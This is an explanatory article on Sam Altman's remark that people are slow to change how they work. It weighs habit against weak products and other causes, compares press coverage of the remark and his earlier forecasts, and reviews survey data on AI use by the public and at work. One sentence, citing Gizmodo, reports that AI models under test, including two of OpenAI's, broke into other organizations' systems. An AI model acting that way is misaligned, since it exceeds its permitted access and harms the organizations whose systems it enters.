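# Sam Altman's claim that changing user behavior is harder than "tech nerds realize"

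## What Altman said on David Senra's podcast

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He has spent years forecasting that artificial intelligence will remake the economy, and in August 2026 he told an interviewer that he had expected the change too soon. He said that the economy has a lot of inertia and that changing people's behavior is "much harder than the tech nerds realize." People who keep using a familiar tool after a better one appears may be set in their ways, or they may have reasons that the makers of the new tool have overlooked.

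Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies, according to the biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). David Senra, who makes podcasts about people who build companies, interviewed him for *Sam Altman on Building OpenAI & Betting on the Impossible*, released on August 23, 2026. The episode runs for more than an hour and is mostly about subjects other than user behavior, such as OpenAI's early bets, the chips and power it needs, and the dangers of AI.

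Altman discusses inertia in a few exchanges near the start of the interview. The longest printed version is an edited Chinese translation on the business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), which gives the questions and answers in order. It is good evidence for the sequence and substance of what Altman said but, as an edited translation, poor evidence for his exact words. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, and The AI Corner, a newsletter whose writer watched the whole interview, quote him in English.

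### From Shopify to Blockbuster

Senra raised the subject by citing Tobi Lütke, who runs Shopify, a company that sells software for online shops. Lütke had told Senra on an earlier episode that 2026 would be the year when every business was open to challengers. He said somebody would build a version of Shopify designed around AI from the start, and he intended to do it himself. So at night he rebuilds his product to find out what he would do if he were starting today.

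In the translation, Altman puts Lütke six to eight months ahead of other chief executives and praises him for testing the tools himself. But he said he "might disagree with him a little bit" about the date. He thinks many software businesses are vulnerable, but not every business is, and some may gain because they have nothing to do with AI. He also thinks people will want experiences without technology and will care more about things like sports teams.

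When Senra asked why software in particular, Altman admitted that he had made a wrong prediction rather than giving a reason. When OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT in 2023, he expected upheaval in the software industry soon, with many companies losing their hold on their customers. That did not happen. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said. People keep doing what they did before, buy from the same company, and want to use their tools in the same way.

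Altman's notion of economic inertia covers two different kinds of behavior. Individuals keep using a tool in the same way, while the decision to keep buying from the same company often belongs to a purchasing department. A firm can stay with its supplier for reasons unrelated to habit, such as an unexpired contract, years of records in the old system, or the need to retrain staff.

Altman said the inertia will make the transition "smoother and slower," and he is grateful for it. But he said it also means that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines." He had first described this as his own mistake about GPT-4, and by saying "we" he extended it to the whole industry.

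Altman next made a comparison with Blockbuster, a chain of film rental shops that people kept using after Netflix began sending DVDs by mail. In the Chinese version, he says the case shows the power of habit. His remark about "tech nerds" follows. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because Blockbuster customers could get a film the same evening instead of waiting for the mail.

Accounts differ on who brought up Blockbuster. In TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), Senra recalls his surprise that people still went there, and Altman agrees. Gizmodo, The Next Web, The AI Corner and the translation in 虎嗅网 all attribute the example to Altman. The Next Web adds that he used to drive past a Blockbuster on the way to school, and The AI Corner credits Senra with a different story, about the software billionaire Larry Ellison watching customers ignore a program that would have solved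 their problem. Altman therefore probably raised the example, but this can't be confirmed without a full English transcript or the recording. The attribution matters little, because even in TechSpot's account Altman accepted the comparison.

### His own inbox

Senra then asked whether Altman ever gets stuck in an old way of doing something when he knows a better one. Altman said he had been waiting for somebody to ask him that, and that the thing he finds most inconsistent about himself is that he has "for 20 years been using computers the same way."

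Altman now has Codex, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. OpenAI first sold it to programmers and has since extended it to office work. Altman said that having Codex should have completely changed how he works. He should not be clicking around, copying text from one messaging app into another, scrolling through his inbox for the least painful message to open, or writing to-do lists and working through them item by item. He still does all of this. He said some part of him believes that "doing this kind of stuff is what it means to work."

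Altman said that if someone asked him, he would sincerely deny liking the old way. Yet "by revealed preference, I have a better way to do it now," he said, and "I still do it that way." According to the translation, he added that this makes no sense unless, deep down, he enjoys the old way or gets some satisfaction from it.

If Altman answers his own email because he likes the feeling of getting through it, that is a preference rather than a habit. He also doesn't mention the most obvious reason for caution, that a clumsy reply sent in the name of OpenAI's chief executive could do harm that outweighs the minutes saved. Checking an agent's drafts takes time too. OpenAI launched Codex as an agent only in 2025, so the "better way" was little more than a year old when he compared it with his 20-year routine.

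The example is also weaker evidence of non-use than it may first appear. Altman said that he could use Codex more for his daily chores, which implies that he already uses it for something. *Codex技术大佬亲自揭秘* (茄子, 2026) summarized an interview with Andrew Ambrosino, who leads work on the Codex desktop application. Ambrosino said that more than 90% of OpenAI's employees use Codex every week, including people in marketing, finance and legal work, and that reading email is among the jobs he wants it to do. An employee who uses Codex every week could still sort all their email by hand.

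### "Mostly a product failure"

Senra asked what it would take for Altman to adopt his own product more fully. Altman first said he did not know. The change was coming gradually, he said, and perhaps that was the answer, since ingrained ways of working only shift bit by bit. He then said that OpenAI also needed to make better products. He said people are "straddling these two worlds," the ordinary computer and the one that Codex operates for them, and cannot tell when to use which. "I think this is mostly a product failure," he said.

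Altman compared AI today to smartphones before the iPhone. Around 2003 or 2004 he carried a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, and most of the technology the iPhone would use already existed. One missing piece was multi-touch, which lets a screen respond to several fingers at once, but he thought the product ideas behind the iPhone mattered more. He believes the technical parts for AI are also there, but "we have not had the iPhone moment."

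Altman described other obstacles in the interview that come from OpenAI's products rather than from users' habits. He feels held back less by the intelligence of the newest models than by how little they know about him and his work, and he would like an agent that reads the internal messages and customer stories he has no time for. The AI Corner also reports that he called OpenAI's former arrangement of separate products confusing, and the name Codex unfortunate because it was never only a coding tool. If users never thought of giving their email to a program sold for writing code, that doesn't show they were stubborn.

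The passage offers two explanations for slow adoption, habit and the product itself. If the cause is habit, the tool is already good enough, and users need training, reminders, a new default setting, or time. Persuasion will do little if the product is at fault, and the remedy is to redesign it. Blockbuster illustrates the first explanation, since people stayed with it even though a better service existed, whereas the iPhone illustrates the second, since people switched once a better device existed. If AI resembles the phones of 2003, its slow adoption is very little evidence that people are stubborn.

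Both causes could be at work, since people will keep their routine if a new product is only slightly better but may change it if the product is far better. Altman seems to hold a view like this, though listeners could easily take away only half of it. Another article on the same Chinese site, 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), lists 23 points from the interview and has Altman blaming his unchanged email routine entirely on the product, while Gizmodo's article is about habit and leaves out the product failure.

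### Three claims in one passage

In a few minutes, Altman moves from a forecast about software companies to a general law of human behavior. He makes three separate claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

- **The forecast claim:** AI's effects on the economy came later than Altman expected in 2023.
- **The speed claim:** people are slow to change how they do things, and so AI is spreading slowly.
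- **The habit claim:** the reason for the slowness is habit.

Altman is the best source for the forecast claim, since it concerns his own expectations. It is also the weakest of the three claims, because a change can come later than an extravagant forecast and still come very fast by ordinary standards. The Next Web points out that he did not say how far off he now thinks the changes are, or which of OpenAI's published forecasts he has given up, so nobody can work out the size of the error.

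The forecast could also have failed because the technology wasn't ready. GPT-4 produced text when a user asked for it, but it could not be trusted to run a long piece of work from start to finish, and a shop that wanted to leave its software supplier in 2023 had no AI product to switch to. Altman assumes that the technology of 2023 could already upend software companies and that customers held it back, but some of what he calls inertia may be the time it took to build such a product.

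Whether AI is spreading slowly depends on the comparison, which could be the internet, the smartphone or investors' hopes. It also depends on what is counted, because hundreds of millions of people can try a product within three years while most of them live and work much as before. The AI Corner reports that OpenAI reaches 900 million people a week, so a lack of awareness is not what is holding AI back.

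Altman's claim that habit keeps people from changing their behavior has the weakest evidence in the interview. He offers one anecdote about DVDs and one about himself, and both show people staying with an old way of doing something without showing why they did.

### The terms

Suppose a family drives to the supermarket every Saturday, and a nearby shop starts taking grocery orders online and delivering them.

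**Adoption** is the share of people or firms that use a new technology. The figure means little without a threshold for what counts as use. Half of all households might have ordered groceries online at some time, a fifth might do it every week and almost none every day, and any of the three could be reported as adoption. **Depth of use** is how often and for how long adopters use the service, and for how much of their shopping. A family that orders one crate of bottled water a month has adopted online shopping but barely uses it. The **diffusion curve** plots adoption over the years. For a successful technology it is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as the remaining non-users run out.

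If our family never orders online, the reason may be **habit**. They get in the car every Saturday without weighing the alternatives. The reason may also be **switching cost**, the time, money, risk or retraining that a change requires. Somebody has to open an account, learn the website, and find out whether the shop sends bruised tomatoes. A family that considers all this and decides against it has made a reasoned choice, even if the new service would be better once they were used to it.

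**Revealed preference** is an economics term for what people's choices show they want, as opposed to what they say they want. If the parents tell a pollster that they hate the supermarket but drive there every Saturday, their revealed preference is for the supermarket. Altman correctly used the term about himself. But a revealed preference shows only what someone chose, not why. The parents might go out of habit, because they dislike bruised tomatoes, or because they secretly like the cheese counter.

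### The rival explanations

There are several possible explanations besides habit. Altman himself gave one in his remarks about the product. Another is that firms reorganize slowly. The introduction to the translation in 虎嗅网 lists purchasing, internal procedures and willingness to hand data to an agent among the things that change more slowly than the models. Gizmodo adds high prices, public anger at data centers, and security fears after AI models under test, including two of OpenAI's, broke into other organizations' systems. TechSpot cites a survey in which most people did not trust chief executives to act responsibly on AI. Many people may also have no task for which they need the product.

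Each explanation leads one to expect something different in the data.

| If the main cause is... | ...one would expect | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | People who have the tool and rate it highly still drift back to the old way; reminders and new defaults raise use with no change to the product | Use that jumps as soon as a better version comes out |
| Weak products | Deep use in the tasks the tool does well and little elsewhere; people who quit complain of errors or bother | People who find the tool faster and more accurate, and still leave it alone |
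| Distrust | Non-users name privacy, safety or the companies as their reason; use is lowest for sensitive matters | Use that rises while trust falls |
| Cost | Wide use of free versions and little of paid ones; use climbs when prices drop or an employer pays | Subscriptions that the employer has paid for and nobody opens |
| No need | Use follows occupation, high among people who write or program and low among roofers | Low use among people whose daily work the tool could plainly do |
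| Slow reorganization of firms | Employees use AI well before company results change; new firms move faster than old ones | Old firms that changed their procedures early and still see little use |

Distrust is a doubtful explanation for users' slowness to change their behavior because, as TechSpot observes, use of AI and hostility to it have grown together. People evidently use things they dislike. Distrust could still limit them to simple tasks, if people who ask a chatbot for recipes won't let an agent into their email.

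A gap between how young and older people use ChatGPT would be consistent with the habit claim, since the young have had less time to form routines, but also with most rival explanations. At a talk in May 2025, Altman called the difference between how a 20-year-old and an older person might use ChatGPT "unbelievable" (Fortune, 2025). He said it reminded him of the arrival of the smartphone, when every child could use one well at once and older people took about three years to work out the basics. But taking three years to learn something is more a switching cost than a habit. Young people, especially students, also need help with different things than their elders do, which could explain some of the gap.

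Habit and the upfront burden of switching are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both produce the same usage record, in which a person has the tool but does not open it. An experiment can separate them. Researchers give one group the tool, pay for it, teach people to use it and help them through the awkward first weeks, which removes most of that burden. Then they stop helping and track whether people keep using it. If they do, the burden of starting was the obstacle. If they go back to the old way even though they rate the tool highly and have tasks that suit it, Altman's account of his inbox begins to look like a fair description of other people's.

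## How news outlets reported the remark, and his earlier forecasts

Outlets drew different stories from the interview. On the evening of its release, the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) focused on the industry's failure to explain itself to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) focused on the concentration of power. Gizmodo reported the line about "tech nerds" on Monday, August 24. TechSpot followed on Tuesday, as did Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, and the financial news site Wallstreetcn ran a short item for Chinese readers, *Altman“认错”*.

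| Outlet | Gist of the headline | Altman's words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | The industry has explained AI's benefits badly | The field has "not done a very good job" |
| SiliconANGLE | Too few hands may end up controlling AI | "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future" |
| Gizmodo | AI will take "a long time" to go mainstream | "We've all been too ambitious on timelines" |
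| TechSpot | Old habits are delaying the AI transition | People "keep wanting to use their tools in the same way" |
| Windows Central | Altman was "wrong" about AI and regrets making it seem "scary" | He was wrong "in terms of the speed"; "a lot of the people building AI" have made it sound frightening |
| Wallstreetcn | The timetable for AI's development is not so fast | "The economy just has so much inertia" |

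### From a slow economy to slow AI

Gizmodo's headline goes furthest beyond its evidence. In the sentences Gizmodo quotes, Altman never uses the word "mainstream" or the phrase "a long time." Gizmodo also reports that he expects AI to take longer than he thought to become as mainstream as Google's search engine or the iPhone, but this is a paraphrase with no supporting quotation. Altman did mention the iPhone, but to criticize OpenAI's products. OpenAI's 900 million weekly users would count as mainstream by most thresholds.

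Gizmodo and TechSpot both start the quotation at "I think I was wrong about a few things." Windows Central starts one sentence earlier, with Altman's failed forecast about the software business. Without that sentence, a reader would reasonably think he was talking about how many people use AI.

TechSpot's Rob Thubron then supported that reading with a survey in which 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, and guessed that Altman had expected far more. The news site it-daily paired the same figure with the remark in *Sam Altman on AI Transformation*. But Altman's failed forecast was about businesses, so it can't be judged by how many adults use chatbots.

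DoNews' *奥尔特曼坦言高估AI普及速度*, a Chinese brief labeled as AI-generated, took the error further when it appeared late on Tuesday. It attributes the comparison with Google and the iPhone to Altman himself, though the comparison probably came from Gizmodo's article of the day before. It also blames habit and inertia and leaves out the product failure.

Wallstreetcn made a different mistake in its headline, which is about the development of AI itself. The article correctly describes the GPT-4 forecast and the inertia of the economy, so the headline would have misled only people who read no further. In the translation that Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reprinted, Altman distinguishes the technology from its adoption, calling AI one of the most incredible technologies ever invented and saying that society and the economy will adapt more slowly. Ten days after the interview came out, he told Axios (2026)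 that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon.

According to Windows Central's headline, Altman regrets that he made AI seem scary. But in the passage the article quotes, he complains about other people who say there is a 25% chance of destroying the world and that they will race ahead anyway. He does accept some blame for the field's poor explanations, which is a different fault from making AI seem scary.

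Two of the less dramatic reports are more useful for judging the claim about habit, because they suggest other causes. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman explained that businesses must change their software, access to data, compliance procedures, budgets and job duters before they can use new models. In that case the obstacle would be slow reorganization rather than habit. But the article doesn't quote him on this, and his translated answer about GPT-4 mentions only suppliers and familiar tools, so the explanation may be SiliconANGLE's own.

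In a passage about public mistrust, the Washington Examiner quotes Altman as saying it is probably good that society has "some built-in inertia" and "some skepticism of rapid change." Someone who avoids AI out of skepticism is making a decision rather than following a routine. Altman therefore uses "inertia" for distrust as well as for routine, and the two call for different remedies.

### Was it a sales pitch?

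Gizmodo also accuses Altman of a "camouflaged sales pitch." It cites as evidence his June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, where he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive gradually enough for humanity to get used to it. On Gizmodo's reading, the slow pace is part of the pitch because gradual change is less frightening.

This does not fit well with Gizmodo's other complaint, that he is backtracking. If he was already promising gradual change in June 2025, he was hardly reversing himself 14 months later. His description of people did change, though. He wrote in the blog post that they get used to new things, but said in the interview that they hold on to old ones.

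The interview was an odd pitch, since Altman blamed his own company's products. Slow customers are also bad news for OpenAI, which wants to raise its yearly revenue from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030, as Schneid (2026) reported for TIME in *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*. But OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web, and investors have some reason to keep investing if they hear that demand is delayed and that a better product would release it. Altman probably had both the truth and his investors in mind, but we can't tell from his motives whether people are in fact slow to change.

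Gizmodo is right that habit is far from the only obstacle, and it also lists AI-powered surveillance and a growing wealth gap. But Altman did address the backlash. TechSpot reports that he called some of the resentment normal and healthy, compared it to reactions to the Industrial Revolution, and said that promises of a basic income overlook how much people value autonomy and a say in their future.

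Altman's remedy is weaker than his diagnosis, because he talks as if the industry mainly needs to explain itself better. Thubron doubts that people who distrust AI executives would believe the explanation. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had a more basic objection in a post quoted by The Next Web. He wrote that marketing won't repair the industry's reputation, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their promises. If Amodei is right, many people keep their old routines because they haven't yet seen anything worth changing them for, rather than out of habit.

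The New World accused Altman of hypocrisy for mocking people in the field who promise a cure for all disease. In his September 2025 blog post *Abundant Intelligence*, which The Independent had reported on, Altman himself wrote that AI with 10 gigawatts of computing power might work out how to cure cancer. The accusation is only half fair, because in the interview he was mocking a bargain in which the public gets cures and cheap goods but gives up its influence over the future, and in the post he called only for a very large amount of electricity.

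### What he withdrew and what he kept

Altman faced the charge that he was walking back years of hype even before the Senra interview. On May 26, 2026, he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office work by then and was "delighted to be wrong." Shopifreaks' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is unlikely to cause* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, quotes him as calling OpenAI "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. In August he made the same judgment about software companies.

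Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, linked the retreat to the share sales that both companies were preparing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, suggested to Schneid that the motive was public opinion, and said it was hard to tell whether the companies had changed their forecasts or were "just trying to change the narrative." Reporters disagreed about who had retreated. Rogelberg wrote that both chief executives had, but a day later Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described two opposing camps, with Altman sounding more optimistic and an Anthropic co-founder still warning of very large job losses.

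How big a reversal it was depends on which of Altman's earlier statements one picks:

- **February 2023:** In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay for OpenAI, he wrote that a gradual transition to AI as capable as people would be better than a sudden one. His gratitude for inertia is consistent with that.
- **January 2024:** At the World Economic Forum in Davos he said that such AI would change the world, and jobs, much less than people think.
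- **January 2025:** He wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.
- **June 2025:** "A lot of jobs will go away," he said on his brother's podcast, in a passage that Rogelberg quotes. He immediately added that people have always been good at finding new things to do.
- **December 2025:** He was worried about the "rate of change that's happening in the world right now," as Fore (2025) reported in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*.

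Altman went from worrying about the speed of change to being grateful for its slowness in under nine months, but "walkback" is too simple a description because he has expressed both views for years. He described to Senra, from memory, the upheaval in software that he says he expected in 2023, but cited nothing he had said or written at the time.

The forecast of January 2025 is the easiest to test, because it had a date and was about companies. Programming changed a great deal, but other office work changed much less. In April 2026 Altman told Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, that for work other than coding OpenAI was "maybe like 10% of the way there." He expected it to "get good at it very fast" (*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison*, transcribed by CEOInterviews.AI, 2026). He was describing an unfinished product, and he didn't blame its users.

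Altman has clearly withdrawn two forecasts, one of quick upheaval in software and one of large early losses of entry-level office jobs. The second withdrawal is partial. He also said in May that the danger he had warned of "still may" come, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Retracts AI Job Cut Prediction*, and he still expects customer support to largely disappear as a human job. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* interprets this as a change in the timing and shape of the disruption he expects. It notes that OpenAI's own 2026 policy paper calls for taxes on automated labor and trials of a 32-hour week, which would be strange requests if the company expected little disruption. Altman has since written that he is "pretty sure" AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed so far, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI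 is net job-creating*.

Altman seems to have withdrawn none of his forecasts about AI's capabilities, and "roughly right" is a fair description of them. In September 2025 he said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that "do things that we ourselves cannot do." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that he also thought AI could plausibly make scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans within a couple of years. In April 2026 he agreed with Collison that "we are somehow in the takeoff," the stage at which AI progress speeds up sharply. By September he was telling Axios that models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities," and that month OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

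One forecast from 2025 falls between the two groups. Altman said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in the economy "in the not very distant future." That depends on how many people hand tasks over to AI and how extensively they use it, as well as on what AI can do. He gave no date, so nobody can say he missed it.

Altman deserves some credit for changing his mind about jobs, since forecasters should revise their views when the data contradict them. The Next Web cites the Yale Budget Lab, which through March 2026 found no meaningful change in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment among workers in jobs highly exposed to AI. But the coming share sale and hostile public opinion also pushed him in that direction, so we can't tell from his change of tone which of the three moved him.

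### What he has said about users elsewhere

Altman's other interviews complicate his story about his inbox. He told Collison in April that working through an AI gave him "much more enjoyment of work," and that Codex would become his main way of using a computer. By his own account, this had not happened by August. He also said in April that he exchanges messages with a few hundred people at OpenAI every day, writes his own rather than leaving them to an agent, and sometimes learns useful things that way.

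In May, Altman gave another reason. He had tried handing his email and his messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, to an AI, but went back to answering them himself. Rogelberg quotes him as saying, "We really do care about our interactions with people." Three months later, Altman told Senra that his own behavior made no sense unless he secretly enjoyed the old way.

Altman had tried the alternative and gone back for a reason he could state, so this was a choice rather than a habit. His May explanation doesn't cover copying text between apps by hand, since that affects nobody's feelings, but it does cover much of the email, the most striking part of his confession. The introduction to the translation at Sina suggests that this sort of lag may explain AI's missing productivity gains better than any economic statistic, but how one executive handles his email is far too little evidence for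 that.

In the April conversation, Altman also said that many people had recently switched from a competitor's coding tool to OpenAI's, and that AI makes such switches easier because users can tell an agent to do the work of moving. Programmers, at least, do change products when switching is easy. As for people outside the industry, the summary of his October 2025 appearance on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, lists among its topics why he is "not worried about teaching normies to use AI." That doesn't quite contradict what he said in August, since people can learn to use a tool and still not bother with it.

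Since August he has talked less about reluctant users and more about eager ones. At a G20 meeting in early September he told Axios, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, that AI had brought the revenge of the "idea guy," the would-be founder who can't build anything himself. He gave the example of a man who used an OpenAI model to write a program and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. New firms have no old routines or suppliers to give up, so if inertia were the main obstacle, one would expect a boom in them. Americans did start more than 3 million businesses in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year. But The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* points out that the boom began during the COVID pandemic, before chatbots were useful. Axios added that most people don't feel they have the time or the AI skills to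 start a company on the side.

At the same meeting, Altman told Axios that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety," meaning work to keep AI systems acting as people intend. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported the same position two weeks later. If OpenAI holds back its best agents, some future delay in adoption will result from that decision rather than from customers' behavior.

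In October, in the *Cheeky Pint* (2026) episode *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, he returned to the subject of users with John Collison, Patrick's brother. He described children of 8 or 10 who make a whole video game with AI and assume that computers have always been supposed to work like this. The children's ease with AI is weak evidence about how readily people change their habits, since they have no clients to lose if the game is bad. Altman then recalled a day when Codex stopped working inside OpenAI. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman said, but it had made him wonder what would happen if they couldn't. OpenAI's programmers had evidently come to depend on Codex within about a year and a half of its launch, though they work for the company that makes it.

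## Surveys of the public and of workers

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, up from 33% in August 2024. About half of those users do so every day.

The 49% includes everyone who ever uses a chatbot. Twenty-four percent of adults use one daily, another 10% several times a week, and 15% less often. So a little over three years after ChatGPT came out, about a third of adults were using chatbots at least several times a week.

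Pew has asked about ChatGPT specifically for longer. The share of adults who said they used it rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The last two yearly gains were 11 and 10 points, so growth has barely slowed.

Pew changed its question in 2026, which complicates both comparisons. It used to ask only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and it counted everyone else as a non-user. Now it asks everyone whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back would have said yes to the old question but should say no to the new one, so the true growth is probably somewhat larger than the published figures.

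Chatbot use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64, and 23% of those 65 and older. People in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up with the young since 2024. Many of them, like Altman, have 20 years of office routine behind them. If long routine were the main obstacle, they should trail well behind people who have barely started work. The large drop comes later in life, when many people have retired and no longer have reports to write. Lack of awareness also matters among people 65 and older, 30% of whom have heard nothing at all about chatbots.

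*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a newer survey. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center polled US adults from May 14 to 18, 2026, and 65% said they had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. That was up from 52% in early 2025.

Three months of growth can't explain the gap between the 49% who ever use a chatbot and the 65% who used a language model in the previous week, because Elon University's figure took more than a year to rise 13 points. The two polls probably reached different kinds of people, or their respondents counted different things as use. The share of people who use these tools is therefore uncertain by 15 points or more, but both organizations found rapid growth.

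Elon also asked how much AI affects people's daily routine. 18% said it already influences theirs heavily, 45% expect it to within five years, and 16% think it will never have a significant effect on them. The gap between 65% and 18% supports one version of Altman's claim. Most people have tried the new tool and many use it weekly, but few have changed their daily routine much because of it.

These figures are all American, and other countries may differ. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reported in April that Gallup and Microsoft planned to survey AI use in more than 140 countries.

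### AI that needs no new habit

To use a chatbot, people have to open a different site or application, think of what to ask, and remember next time that it is there. They see an AI summary at the top of search results without doing any of this, because they type the same words into the same box as before.

If habit holds people back, AI built into products they already use should spread more easily. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read AI summaries in search results, 11 points more than said they use a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that by December, 77% saw them at least sometimes. The two figures don't show a trend, because people can see a summary without reading it.

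This mildly supports Altman's claim. But reading two sentences already on the page also takes less effort than conversing with a chatbot, and it requires no account and no learning. This lower effort could explain the 11 points as well as habit does. In February, 30% of adults said they did not read the summaries, and reading drops off sharply among people 65 and older. The trouble of going somewhere new can't be what stops these non-readers.

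AI inside familiar products also makes surveys harder to trust, because they can count only the AI that people recognize. Pew has asked people since 2022 how often they think they interact with AI. The share answering "several times a day" or more was 28% in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 22% in February 2024 and 36% in February 2026. AI did not become rarer between 2022 and 2024, so the drop probably came from people starting to think of AI as chatbots and no longer counting the software that sorts their mail or recommends films.

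### Use at work

Altman's example was his own office work, and the largest surveys of AI at work come from Gallup, a polling company that also sells advice and training to managers. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that in 2023, when the company first measured use, 21% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year and 11% at least a few times a week. The table continues the series with figures from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which the company updates each quarter.

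| Date of survey | Use AI at work a few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Adoption and depth of use have both grown, and depth has grown faster. The share of users who use AI daily rose from one in five in the second quarter of 2025 to three in ten by August 2026. If people were trying AI and then returning to their old habits, one would expect the number of occasional users to grow and daily use to stay flat. Some individuals may well return to their old habits, since the totals would not show people who quit if others replaced them.

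Employers have also adopted AI quickly. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees who say their organization has introduced AI rose from 38% in late 2025 to 41% in February 2026, 47% in May and 49% in August. Earlier figures aren't comparable because Gallup added a "don't know" option in the third quarter of 2025, which about one in five employees now choose.

Gallup compares the 49% whose employer has introduced AI with the 32% who use it regularly, and concludes that introducing AI does not guarantee use. The conclusion is correct, but the gap between the figures is weak evidence for it, because many of the 32% may not be among the 49%. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes Gallup as suggesting that some employees use personal AI tools or don't know what their employer is doing. An employer can also introduce AI without giving it to everyone, as when a bank installs a fraud detector but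 gives its tellers no AI tools.

A better measure is how many people use AI in organizations that make it available to their staff. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports that in February 2026, 67% of leaders in such organizations used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of employees who don't manage anyone. Roughly half of the people with access to AI at work were therefore using it regularly.

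The differences in AI use between job levels don't fit a simple habit explanation either. Leaders have usually worked longest and had the most time to form habits, yet their use has grown fastest. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, regular use among leaders across all organizations rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in the second quarter of 2026, while among employees who don't manage anyone it rose from 9% to 26%. Leaders spend more of the day writing, planning and analyzing, which a chatbot can help with. Use also differs by industry. In August 2026, daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the seven other industries that Gallup tracks. Use follows the kind of work people do, as one would expect if much of the non-use came from lack of need.

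Other surveys of workers report different levels of AI use, so people can cite credible figures to argue that it is spreading either slowly or quickly. In the same month that Gallup found 50% of employees using AI of any kind at work, Pew, which asked only about chatbots, found 38% of employed adults using them for work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) gives a figure of 28% for use at least weekly, from a two-year study that Gallup carried out with two other organizations. That is lower than the 32% in Gallup's quarterly series, even though the quarterly series has a stricter threshold.

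The GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, also measures the hours people spend using AI at work. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025, but time spent using it made up only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they spend about 14% of their working time using AI, or between five and six hours of a 40-hour week. The tracker estimates the time saved at 2.2% of all working hours, or about two hours a week for each user.

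Those users still do most of their work without AI. So far, they mainly do certain tasks faster. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found in November that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think. In Gallup's May survey, 65% of employees at organizations with AI said it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization gets work done. Altman's unchanged routine is typical in this respect.

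People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and the 65% includes employees who seldom or never use AI. The figure is better evidence of opinions about AI at work than of its effects.

### Why people with access don't use it

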